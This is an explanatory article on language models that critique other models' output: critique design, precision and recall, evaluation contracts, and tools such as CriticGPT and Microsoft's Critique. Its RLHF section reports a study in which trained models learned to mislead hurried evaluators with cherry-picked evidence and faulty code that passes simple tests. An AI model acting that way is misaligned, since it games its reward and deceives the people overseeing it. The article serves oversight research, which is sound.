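# Using language models to critique the work of other models

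## What it means for one model to critique another's work

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a request. People now use such models to write software, proofs, medical notes and research reports, and much of this work is too long or too hard for anyone to check line by line. One response is to have a second model, the *critic*, look for faults in what the first model, the *author model*, produced. The two may be different systems, or one system given two sets of instructions. The critic writes a *critique*, which names specific faults in the work and gives a reason for each. Each claimed fault is a *finding*, and a finding can be mistaken. The critic may also give a *verdict*, which is an overall decision on the work, such as pass or fail.

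*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a short example. The task was to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory called "/safedir". The author model, a version of ChatGPT, wrote a function that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir". The critic objected that this is insecure, because a user could get round the check with a symbolic link (an entry in one directory that points to a file in another) or with a directory of a similar name. The function would open "/safedir_private/passwords", for example, because that path also starts with "/safedir". The critic recommended a different Python routine, `commonpath()`, which compares whole directory names.

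That critique contains two findings, each with its reason, and a suggested repair. Distinguishing findings from repairs is useful because here the findings are right but the repair is incomplete. `commonpath()` also works only on the text of the path, so it would let a symbolic link through unless the function resolved links first. The critique gives no verdict, though a critic required to give one would presumably fail the function.

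### Precision and recall

A critic can report a fault that is not there, which is a *false alarm*, or it can miss one that is. Two fractions keep track of these errors. Suppose a critique contains *n* findings, of which *t* describe real and distinct faults, and the work contains *f* faults altogether. Then

precision = *t* / *n*  and  recall = *t* / *f*.

Suppose a program has five faults. If a critic reports four findings, three of them real, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. If the same critic is told to list everything that might be wrong and reports ten findings, four of them real, its recall rises to 4/5 and its precision falls to 2/5. Adding findings can't lower recall, because the faults already found still count. It lowers precision whenever the new findings are right less often than the existing ones. They usually are, because a critic that must lengthen its list has to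 include suspicions it would otherwise have left out. McAleese and colleagues saw both effects. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

How long should the list be, then? That depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built a code reviewer at OpenAI, weigh the expected saving from a finding against the cost of checking it and the damage if it is false. Write *p* for the probability that the finding is correct, *S* for what a correct finding saves, *V* for the cost of checking it and *F* for the damage a false alarm does. The finding is worth reporting when

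*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,  that is, when *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

If a missed bug would waste two hours later, checking a report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, the critic should report a suspected bug when it is more than about 12% likely to be real. If the fault is a misspelt comment that would waste only two minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the critic shouldn't report it even when certain. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall for this reason. Developers who get too many false alarms stop using the tool, and it then catches none of their bugs.

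### The problem critics were meant to solve

The first proposals for critics came out of a difficulty with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, hired labelers write examples of good answers, and the developers train the model to imitate them. Labelers then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developers use these rankings to train a separate *reward model*, which predicts how well a labeler would like a given answer. Finally, the language model answers a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Labelers preferred the answers of a model trained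 this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but had not had this training.

RLHF saves effort largely because people rank answers instead of writing them. But the reward model learns what labelers approve of, which matches what is correct only as far as labelers can tell the difference. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while its correctness barely changed. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one reading set-up, and by 18 percentage points in programming. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick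 evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

These were small, older models, and the evaluators were in a hurry, so we can infer little about present systems from the size of the effect. But the mechanism does not depend on model size, because this kind of training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Giving the judge more time will not always help, either. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer assess a whole solution or verify the reference answer they would compare it with.

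In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) anticipated tasks where the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to notice. These are harder to supervise than tasks a person can demonstrate, or tasks a person cannot perform but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. For the hardest tasks, they imagined a system that learns both to give answers and to point out flaws in them.

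### Is finding a fault easier than avoiding one?

The proposal only helps if pointing out flaws in work is, in some useful sense, easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The usual reason given is that evaluation requires less search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that an author must search a vast space of possibilities for something that satisfies several constraints at once, whereas an evaluator starts with a candidate to check.

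Fault-finding also has a purely logical advantage. Calling a program correct means claiming that it handles every permitted input properly. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) expresses this claim as H(*x*) ⇒ P(*x*), where H(*x*) means that the input *x* meets the stated conditions and P(*x*) means that the program handles it properly. A critic can therefore refute the whole claim by finding one input that meets the conditions but gets the wrong output.

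An error that a critic finds can also be very easy to confirm. Suppose the author of a solution to a puzzle must set many variables to true or false so that every clause of a long formula holds. A critique need only name one clause that fails, and the reader can ignore the rest of the formula. Marro and colleagues call this kind of evidence a *witness*, and their other examples include a counterexample to a lemma and a failing test. Someone who could never certify a fifty-page proof may well be able to tell whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A confirmed witness proves the work wrong, but the absence of one shows only that these critics found no error within this budget.

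The logical argument shows that a witness is easy to confirm, but finding one can still be hard. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 subtly wrong programs from programming contests and asked models for an input on which each would fail. The best model of early 2025 managed this for under 9% of them, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Showing the models a correct solution hardly helped. The researchers had picked programs whose errors were hard to expose, and the 9% figure is out of date because models have improved greatly since. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that whoever can solve a problem can find the flaw in someone else's attempt.

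Other results give more support to the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then mark their own steps. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model could match its own success rate by marking every step as correct, though, so exceeding that rate is less impressive than it sounds. In code review, Trębacz and colleagues found that their model reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. Their test included only bugs that reviewers had already found, so it doesn't show how well the model would find bugs that everyone had missed.

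"Checking is easier" covers several claims. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recognising a fact from recalling it, checking a computation from carrying it out, and preferring good writing from being able to produce it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and in some kinds of task the advantage of checking shrinks or reverses.

Omissions can be harder for a critic to catch than wrong statements, because there is nothing on the page to test. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on notes summarising medical consultations. They measured how often a judge with access to the transcript scored a flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the scores were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it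 was an omission. These judges had no room to reason before answering, which may have lowered their scores. It helped to list the facts established in the transcript first, then look for each one in the note. One prompt that used this method and allowed reasoning flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the clean ones. The best of the eight original designs flagged 8% of the notes with omissions at a similar false-alarm rate.

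The same weakness appears in answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, and models detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a missing entry, the reviewer has to work out what belongs on the list, which was the author's job.

A critic sometimes needs the author's knowledge to judge the work. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption that checking work is easier than producing it fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" requires answering the question. They add that checking becomes easier again if the author must also explain the answer, because the critic can examine the explanation. Sometimes the critic lacks only a document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that the best judge without the source material reached a balanced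 accuracy of 0.587 (the average of its success on faulty and on sound items), while the worst judge with the material reached 0.775. Access to the source therefore made more difference than the choice of judge. A document won't help if the critic lacks the necessary expertise, or if the judgement depends on a prediction that nobody can yet test.

When a task has many right answers, producing one can be easier than judging whether an arbitrary answer is right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit than to outline exactly. For example, a model asked for two networks that differ in structure can choose an easy case, such as one network with three links and another with four. A critic has to judge whatever pair it is given, and deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ in structure may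 be far harder.

So the critic has an advantage, but a limited one. It is greatest when a possible fault is in one identifiable place and a short test can confirm it or rule it out.

### What critiques are for

Critiques have three common uses. The original use is to help a human judge, who reads the findings and then decides. The second is to give the author, whether a model or a person, something to act on. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments. The third is as a training signal, where the critic's judgement replaces a labeler's and no person needs to read the critique. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that where no exact test exists, choosing outputs by such a judgement raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct.

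A critic tuned for one use may work badly for another. Trębacz and colleagues want a critic used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they tolerate false alarms there because these don't take up a programmer's time. When a critic comments on a colleague's code, they would rather it miss some mistakes than raise false alarms.

Using models to critique other models has a short history. In May 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and that November Leike and colleagues proposed using trained models to help people evaluate the next ones. In June 2022 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. That December Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.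 OpenAI's CriticGPT, the critic in the "/safedir" example, followed in June 2024. By October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was examining more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, and by August 2026 Fox and colleagues described a model judge as the standard check on clinical notes drafted by other models.

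## How a critique differs from a summary, a score and a revision

Someone who asks a model to "review" a document may get back a summary, a score, a rewritten document or a critique. An invented example shows how much these differ in what they let a reader find out. Suppose a model has written this research note, working from a city's traffic report:

> After the city painted cycle lanes on Harbour Road, injuries to cyclists there fell from 50 a year to 40. Cycle trips along the road fell from 500,000 a year to 320,000. A trip along Harbour Road has therefore become safer for cyclists, and the city should paint lanes on its other main roads.

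The third sentence draws a false inference. Fifty injuries in 500,000 trips is 10 per 100,000 trips, and 40 in 320,000 is 12.5, so on these figures the risk per trip rose by a quarter. The note also omits that, according to the city's report, the injury count for the second year leaves out one of the two local hospitals. That hospital had not yet sent in its figures, so the number of injuries may not have fallen at all.

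A second model, asked for a summary, might write:

> Cycle lanes on Harbour Road cut injuries to cyclists by a fifth and made the road safer. The city should paint lanes on its other main roads.

A reader of this summary could not tell that the inference is false, because the summary repeats the conclusion without the trip numbers, which were the only means of testing it. The summary also adds a small error. The note reported a fall *after* the city painted the lanes, but the summary presents the lanes as the cause. A better summary would avoid this error but still repeat the false conclusion, because a faithful summary has to report what the note concluded.

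A model asked for a score might return "6/10". This gives the reader some reason to distrust the note but doesn't show which part to distrust. The model may have taken off marks for the inference, for the missing caveat, or because the note is short. A reader who thinks the note deserves an 8 also has no specific criticism to check or dispute. Separate marks for accuracy and clarity would narrow down the problem a little but wouldn't identify the faulty sentence.

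Scores can rest on reasons that a reader could check, but the reasons tend to disappear when someone adds them up. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, test "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each of their 100 tasks comes with about 39 criteria on average, such as a particular fact that the report must state. A judge model decides whether the report meets each criterion and adds a short justification. A decision of this kind is close to a finding, because a reader can look at the report and see whether the judge was right. The researchers then combine the decisions:

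score = 100 × (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the positive weights).

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the report should not contain, such as dangerous medical advice. The researchers keep the final percentage between 0 and 100. That percentage no longer shows which facts were missing or wrong.

A score also depends heavily on the judge. Reports from Zhong and colleagues' best system scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order under all three judges, though two of the weaker systems changed places. So a score can be a reasonable way to compare several pieces of work under one judge, but it gives little information about what is wrong with any of them.

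A model asked to improve the note might produce this revision:

> After the city painted cycle lanes on Harbour Road, injuries to cyclists there fell from 50 a year to 40. The city should paint lanes on its other main roads, where it can expect a similar fall in injuries.

The revision removes the false inference, but someone who reads only the revision never learns that it existed. Someone who compares the two versions can see that the model removed a claim, but not whether it did so because the claim was false or because the note read better without it. The revision also still lacks the caveat, and it adds a prediction that nothing in the city's report supports. The reader has to review the revision from scratch to find out whether it is better than the original. A list of changes with a reason for each would solve much of this problem, but that list would be a critique. Some review set-ups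 also forbid the reviewer to edit the work.

Finally, a model asked for a critique might return three findings:

> 1. The third sentence is false. The note's own figures give 10 injuries per 100,000 trips before the lanes and 12.5 after, so the risk per trip rose.
> 2. The note omits a limitation that appears in the city's report. The second year's count leaves out one of the two hospitals, so the fall in injuries may not be real.
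> 3. The note gives no figure for cycle trips before the lanes, so a reader cannot compare the two years.

Here the reader can confirm that the inference is false by doing two divisions with numbers from the note. The second finding is also correct, but checking it requires the city's report. The third is a false alarm, because the note gives a figure of 500,000 trips.

Each finding in the critique is specific enough for a reader to refute if it is wrong, but the critique is not inherently more reliable than the summary, the score or the revision. A reader who accepted all three findings without checking them would pick up a new mistake.

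### Critique as a step towards revision

Developers often ask for a critique and a revision together, hoping that a model will revise better if it first writes down what is wrong. Anthropic used this procedure to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, and sent it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answered, often harmfully, they asked it to identify specific ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer without that content.

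The researchers repeated this cycle to get four revisions for each of about 183,000 requests. They had written 16 principles, each stressing a different aspect of harm, and drew one at random for each cycle. They then trained a new model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. The critiques were used to produce better revisions. They did not go into the training data, and no person had to read them.

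Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique step was necessary by skipping it and asking for a revision directly. A reward model for harmlessness scored both kinds of revision. Smaller models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For larger models the critique made no noticeable difference, although scores after a critique were always slightly higher.

The researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Their published example starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The first critique correctly identifies that the answer gives practical help with a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The later critiques are worse.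 The second describes the answer as "perfect". The third criticizes the answer for not saying that theft is illegal, although it did. The fourth is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children, and the fourth revision leaves out the illegality.

This sequence shows why an improved revision is weak evidence that the critique before it was correct, even though some tests score a critique by the revision it leads to. The instruction to revise already listed the kinds of content to remove, so the model had most of the guidance it needed even without a correct critique. Harmful advice is also easy to remove by deleting all of it. A model told to remove any errors from the Harbour Road note would have to work out the injury rates before it knew which sentence to change, so writing a critique first might help more there. The experiment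 doesn't settle that, because it covered only one kind of fault and measured only harmlessness, using a reward model that Bai and colleagues considered less reliable at high scores.

Current models are far stronger than those of 2022, so the finding that the larger 2022 models gained little from a critique doesn't show whether current models need one. The design of the test is still useful, because it takes a comparison of revisions made with and without a critique to show what the critique contributes.

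### Microsoft's Critique feature

On March 30, 2026, Microsoft announced Critique, a feature for Researcher. Researcher is the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that gathers information from the web and a user's work files and writes a report. With Critique, one of OpenAI's GPT models writes the draft, and one of Anthropic's Claude models reviews it.

In the Critique feature of Microsoft's Researcher agent, Claude revises the draft as well as commenting on it. Microsoft's support page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as a step that "checks and improves a draft report before it's delivered". Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models*, reports that the reviewing model examines the draft and then generates an enhanced report. It checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers everything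 the user asked for, and whether each key claim has a precise citation. Microsoft says it wants the reviewer to strengthen the report without becoming a second author.

The feature combines critique with revision, and it delivers a revision. The support page describes no separate list of findings for the user. If GPT wrote the Harbour Road note and Claude spotted the false inference, the user would presumably receive a better note but no warning that the first draft had the risk backwards. That may be enough for someone who just wants a good report, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how often the drafting model makes such mistakes, or whether Claude has "corrected" something that was right.

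Microsoft launched a second feature, Model Council, at the same time. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and a cover letter describes where the two reports agree and differ. The letter is a comparative summary, so it can show readers which points to check without establishing which report is mistaken or why.

The result that attracted most attention for Researcher with Critique, which adds a reviewing step, came from DRACO. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), reports a lead of 7.0 points (standard error 1.90), or 13.88%, over Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Perplexity's system was the best in the DRACO paper, from which Microsoft took its rivals' scores. The percentage matches the 50.4 that this system scored with GPT-5.2 as judge, since 7.0 is about 13.9% of 50.4.

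A lead of more than three standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is between two companies' whole products, which can differ in their search tools, instructions and models, as well as in whether a second model reviews the draft. Zhong and colleagues caution that such differences make it hard to attribute a system's performance to any one part, and they recommend experiments that vary the parts systematically. The 7.0-point lead therefore can't be credited to critique. GeekWire's *GPT drafts, Claude critiques* nevertheless presented the 13.8% as an improvement from the multi-model approach.

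Microsoft also compared Researcher with Critique to Researcher's single-model version. This comparison is more informative because it removes the differences between Microsoft's system and Perplexity's. According to Shapiro (2026), in *Microsoft Adds Multi-Model AI to Copilot Researcher to Improve Trust*, GPT-5.2 judged both, and the version with Critique scored higher by 3.33 on breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 on presentation and 2.58 on factual accuracy. Citation quality also improved, and the gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. This is fair evidence that the added step raises the reports' scores.

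It still doesn't isolate the critique, because the added step brings in several things at once. A second model works on the report, the system spends more computation, and the second model may rewrite whatever it likes. Separating these would take at least three more versions of Researcher:

- one in which Claude rewrites GPT's draft without first looking for faults;
- one in which GPT reviews and revises its own draft;
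- one in which Claude lists the faults and GPT makes the changes.

If the first of these did as well as the full feature, the improvement would be due to the rewriting, as it largely was for the bigger models in Anthropic's experiment. If the second did as well, another company's model would be unnecessary. Shapiro's account includes no such controls.

The gain in factual accuracy is weaker evidence that Claude is catching errors than it might seem, because of how DRACO measures accuracy. On average a task has about 20 accuracy criteria that reward a report for stating something correctly, and fewer than one that penalises it for a particular false statement. A reviser can therefore raise the accuracy score by adding facts that the draft lacked, without correcting any of its errors. A false inference like the one about Harbour Road might not lower the score if no criterion covered it. Microsoft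 attributes the improvement to the reviewer's challenges to weak claims, which may be right, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether the reviser corrected claims or added them.

### When models do something other than critique

A developer can choose to have a reviewer revise work instead of critiquing it. Models also stray from critique without anyone intending it, most simply by completing the task in front of them without mentioning its faults.

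In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models object to flawed questions without being asked to look for flaws. They took questions that combine text with pictures and had models damage them, for example by removing the picture, hiding part of it or making it contradict the text. Other models and then human annotators checked the results, leaving 3,146 questions that no one could properly answer. In one published example, the question asks for the name of a structure at the base of the skull, but the picture is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 answered confidently anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

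Li and colleagues found that 14 models objected to flawed inputs 33.2% of the time on average. They counted only explicit statements that something was wrong. A model that silently corrected the question and answered the corrected version got no credit, so the remaining two-thirds includes some cases in which the model may have detected the flaw. This strict rule fits the distinction between critique and revision, because the user learns nothing about a fault that the model fixes without mentioning it.

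The models differed much more in how often they objected than in how well they explained their objections. GPT-5.1 objected to only 31.7% of the flawed questions, but its diagnoses of those averaged 1.79 out of 2. The Qwen3-VL models objected to between 53% and 60% and diagnosed the flaws somewhat less precisely. Li and colleagues also found that models which reason before answering often identified a question's flaw while reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

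This result suggests that someone who has a model summarise the Harbour Road note shouldn't assume the note is sound because the model raised no complaint. The 33.2% is not an estimate of how often a current critic would miss a fault in another model's work, because the test used flaws in users' questions and models that are no longer the newest. It also doesn't show how much an explicit request for objections would help.

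Explicitly asking for a critique is not always enough to get one, either. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asked nine models to critique 1,227 photographs that people had posted to an online forum for criticism. Each photograph had at least three written critiques from other members. The main prompt told the models to be "specific and constructive", but the smaller models tended to present likely flaws as intentional choices, and stayed positive throughout where human critics diagnosed problems and suggested repairs. Similarly, a critic of the Harbour Road note might write that "by concentrating on the total number of injuries, the note keeps its message clear". A reader would take this as praise, even though concentrating on the total is what is wrong with the note.

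The researchers noticed this while reading examples and don't say how often it happened. A photograph is also a hard case, because a dark corner or a blurred figure may be deliberate, whereas no one reverses an injury rate for stylistic effect. The habit also seems to fade in more capable models, since the largest models in the study answered the photographer's question and named the defect.

Even those models wrote longer and less selective critiques than people did. The human critics wrote 54 words on average and concentrated on a few points, while every model wrote between 101 and 151 words under the main prompt and the models covered nearly every aspect of a photograph. When a critique comments on everything, the photographer has to work out which remarks matter. When Ghiasvand and colleagues gave the models the title and description but no picture, the critiques resembled the human ones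 almost as much as before, so some of the remarks may not have depended on the photograph at all.

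## What the critic is given and what it must return

A request for a "specific and constructive" critique, like the one the photography models received, leaves a lot open. It doesn't settle which faults matter, how many to report, or what to write when nothing is wrong. An *evaluation contract* settles these points in advance. It is the stated terms of a review: what the critic sees, by what criteria it judges, what it may do, what it must return and who decides afterwards. In practice it is usually a page or so of instructions in the critic's prompt. A contract for reviewing the Harbour Road note might read:

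> The author had the city's traffic report and had to say whether the painted lanes made cycling on Harbour Road safer. Review the attached note as an answer to that question. Look for false statements, conclusions that don't follow from the figures, and omissions that would change the conclusion. Ignore style. You may consult the city's report and use a calculator, but do not edit the note. For each finding, quote the passage, name the fault, explain its consequences, and mark it serious or minor. For an omission, quote the part of the report the note should have mentioned. If you find no fault, write "no fault found". Fail the note if it contains a serious fault. An editor will read your findings and decide what to change.

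### The work, the task and the criteria

The critic needs the task as well as the work, because whether something is a fault often depends on what the author had to do. Without the task, a critic might object that the note ignores what the lanes cost, although nobody asked about cost. Models raise such objections even when they can see the task. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs along with the written requirement for each. They collected 4,190 explanations in which a model rejected a program that its benchmark listed as correct. In 14.1% of these, the model faulted the program for breaking an unstated requirement, and in 11.7% it misread the written one. The largest group, 48.2%, claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. Some of the objections were probably right, because Farrag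 (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, later found real defects in some of the programs listed as correct.

The task can be faulty too. One of these programming tasks is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its worked example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. No program can satisfy both the instruction and the example, so a contract should let the critic report a problem with the task.

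The critic should also mark where the work under review begins and ends. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service that examines proposed changes to a program. The service labels bugs that existed before the change "pre-existing", so that the author of a small change isn't blamed for someone else's old mistakes.

Written criteria help most where the critic couldn't infer them. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives an example from OpenAI. One of the company's programs sends a notification named `rawResponseItem/completed`. Changing the last word to `done` looks like harmless tidying, and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. So the developers added a rule to a file the critic reads, prohibiting changes that break such notifications.

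OpenAI tested its reviewer on known violations of rules like this one. The reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to report when it was given the rules, compared with 58.3% in the control condition. Some improvement is expected when a critic is told what to look for, and Srikanth gives no figure for added false alarms. A more useful finding is that broad rules created noise, while small sets of rules worked better, especially when each covered a particular part of the code and described an acceptable alternative, such as keeping the old name and adding a second notification beside it.

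### Evidence, tools and editing

The critic of the Harbour Road note can't discover the missing hospital without the city's report. In code review, the rest of the program serves the same purpose as that report. Earlier reviewers mostly worked from a *diff*, a list of the lines a change adds and removes. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the whole codebase and run code.

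More evidence doesn't guarantee success. When Anthropic gave two of its models all the code relevant to a bug that it fixed in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

A tool also helps only if the critic uses it on the work as submitted. Farrag gave a coding agent from OpenAI 300 short programs to review, with permission to run them. The agent used commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so it never tested whether the original was faulty. All 171 reviews ended in rejection. A contract could guard against this by requiring the critic to run the original before anything else.

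A critic that is allowed to edit the work can introduce a fault while trying to fix one that doesn't exist. Six models in Farrag's study proposed repairs for programs that they had wrongly rejected. After Farrag excluded the programs that turned out to have real defects, 35 of the remaining 121 repairs failed the tests or would not run. If the critic can only suggest changes, the author can refuse such repairs.

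A ban on editing can be too broad, because a critic that can't create any files may be unable to run the test that would confirm a suspected problem. One solution is to give it a disposable copy of the work, so it can experiment without changing the original.

### The form of a finding

The quoted passage shows the reader where to look and can prevent some false alarms. If the critic had been required to quote the note's sentence on cycle trips, it might not have claimed that the 500,000 figure in that sentence was missing. Anthropic similarly suggests that, in its Code Review service, a finding about what code does should cite the file and line, because a function's name is poor evidence of its behaviour.

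If the critic doesn't include the consequence of a true finding, the reader has to work out whether it matters. A finding that the second year's count leaves out one hospital might deserve a footnote or might overturn the conclusion.

A severity label lets a reader start with the worst faults, provided everyone means the same thing by it. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the company's reviewer posts only findings with priority P0 or P1, to keep attention on serious risks. Yet one of OpenAI's sample instructions is "Flag typos and grammar issues as P0 issues." With that instruction, a team can have the reviewer report typos, which it would otherwise leave out, as top-priority findings.

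Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. Jin and Chen compared three prompts on the same programs. The first asked only whether the program met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for both an explanation and a corrected program. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the supposedly correct programs under the first prompt and 73% under the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 26% to 36%.

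Farrag repeated the comparison in November 2026 with six newer models and found a smaller effect. The share of correct programs that the models rejected rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. Farrag then checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found that many of these rejections had been right. With the labels corrected, the rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%, and both prompts let through about 1% of the faulty programs. Giving reasons may increase false rejections less in stronger models. Before the correction, the rate rose by 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but by only 1.9 for the larger Claude Opus 5.5.

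Farrag estimates the results for 100 programs of which 10 are faulty. The longest prompt would wrongly reject 5.3 correct programs instead of 3.3, but it would also supply about nine repairs that pass the tests. The repairs seem worth the two extra false alarms if a programmer is going to read the findings, but they have no benefit if software reads only the verdict.

### No fault, failure and the final decision

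A critic told only to "list the faults" has no good way to handle sound work. The request implies that there are faults, and models tend to accept such assumptions. Farrag cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which agents damaged correct work on six kinds of task when the researchers told them it was faulty.

An explicit "no fault found" also distinguishes a clean review from one that never finished. If Anthropic's Code Review service runs out of time, it records the timeout in a status line, and the change can still go ahead. A programmer who looked only for comments on the code might see none whether the review was clean or unfinished.

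Without a threshold for failure, the verdict depends on how heavily the critic happens to weigh small faults. Even with a threshold, how reliable a "fail" is depends on how common faulty work is. On Farrag's corrected figures, if 10 programs in 100 are faulty, about 35% of the programs rejected under the longest prompt are correct. The share drops to 12% if 30 in 100 are faulty, although the critic is no more accurate. A team whose work is mostly sound therefore has more reason to check a rejection before letting it block anything.

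The last term specifies who acts on the findings. If nobody has that job, a serious warning may go unread, or the critic's verdict may become the decision by default. Anthropic's Code Review service never blocks a change by itself, but a team can choose to have its own software count the serious findings and block any change that has one.

### When a finding is worth reporting

Findings cost the reader time, so a contract also needs a rule for what to leave out. Setting the expected gain in Trębacz and colleagues' formula, *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*, to zero gives the break-even probability

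*p* = (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

As before, *S* is what a correct finding saves, *V* is the effort of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. The break-even probability exceeds 1 exactly when *V* is greater than *S*. The table applies the rule to invented cases, with all three quantities in minutes.

| Suspected fault | *S* | *V* | *F* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug, described in words | 120 | 5 | 10 | 12% |
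| Serious bug, with an input that triggers it | 120 | 1 | 10 | 8% |
| Minor bug, described in words | 20 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Minor bug, with an input that triggers it | 20 | 1 | 10 | 37% |
| Typo in a comment, slow to check | 2 | 5 | 10 | 125% |
| Typo in a comment, with the word quoted | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 42% |

Evidence that makes a finding quicker to check lowers the threshold for reporting it. The effect is larger for minor bugs, because checking time matters more in deciding whether they are worth reporting.

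How certain the critic must be before reporting a typo depends heavily on the assumptions. If the critic quotes the misspelt word, a reader needs perhaps 15 seconds to check it instead of five minutes, and 42% certainty is enough. In Trębacz and colleagues' own example, the typo is in a personal research notebook. Correcting it saves almost nothing, so *S* is close to zero and the critic should leave it out, however easy it is to check.

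Even a worthwhile typo report saves little time. At 90% certainty, the quickly checked typo saves about a minute and a half on average, while a serious bug at 50% certainty saves 50 minutes. The formula also treats each finding separately, but a reader who has just gone through thirty typos may skip the next comment, which could be about a serious bug. A cap on minor findings can help. Anthropic's sample instructions for its Code Review service allow five per review and ask for a count of the rest.

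### GitHub's Rubber Duck

In April 2026 GitHub released an experimental critic called Rubber Duck for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. The critic belongs to a different *model family* from the author model. Models in a family come from one developer and share much of their training, so GitHub hopes that a critic from another family will have fewer blind spots in common with the author model. In May GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for sessions where a GPT model does the work, and upgraded the GPT critic that reviews Claude's work.

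GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a setup in which the main agent, which is the author model, gives the critic a plan, code or tests. The critic can read the codebase, but it can't edit files or run commands that would change the user's system. For each issue, it states the problem and its impact and recommends a specific change. It classifies issues as blocking, which would stop the work from succeeding; non-blocking, which the author should fix to improve quality; or suggestions. GitHub configured the critic to ignore style, formatting, naming and grammar in comments, and to say so when it finds no issues. The main agent decides what to do with the critique.

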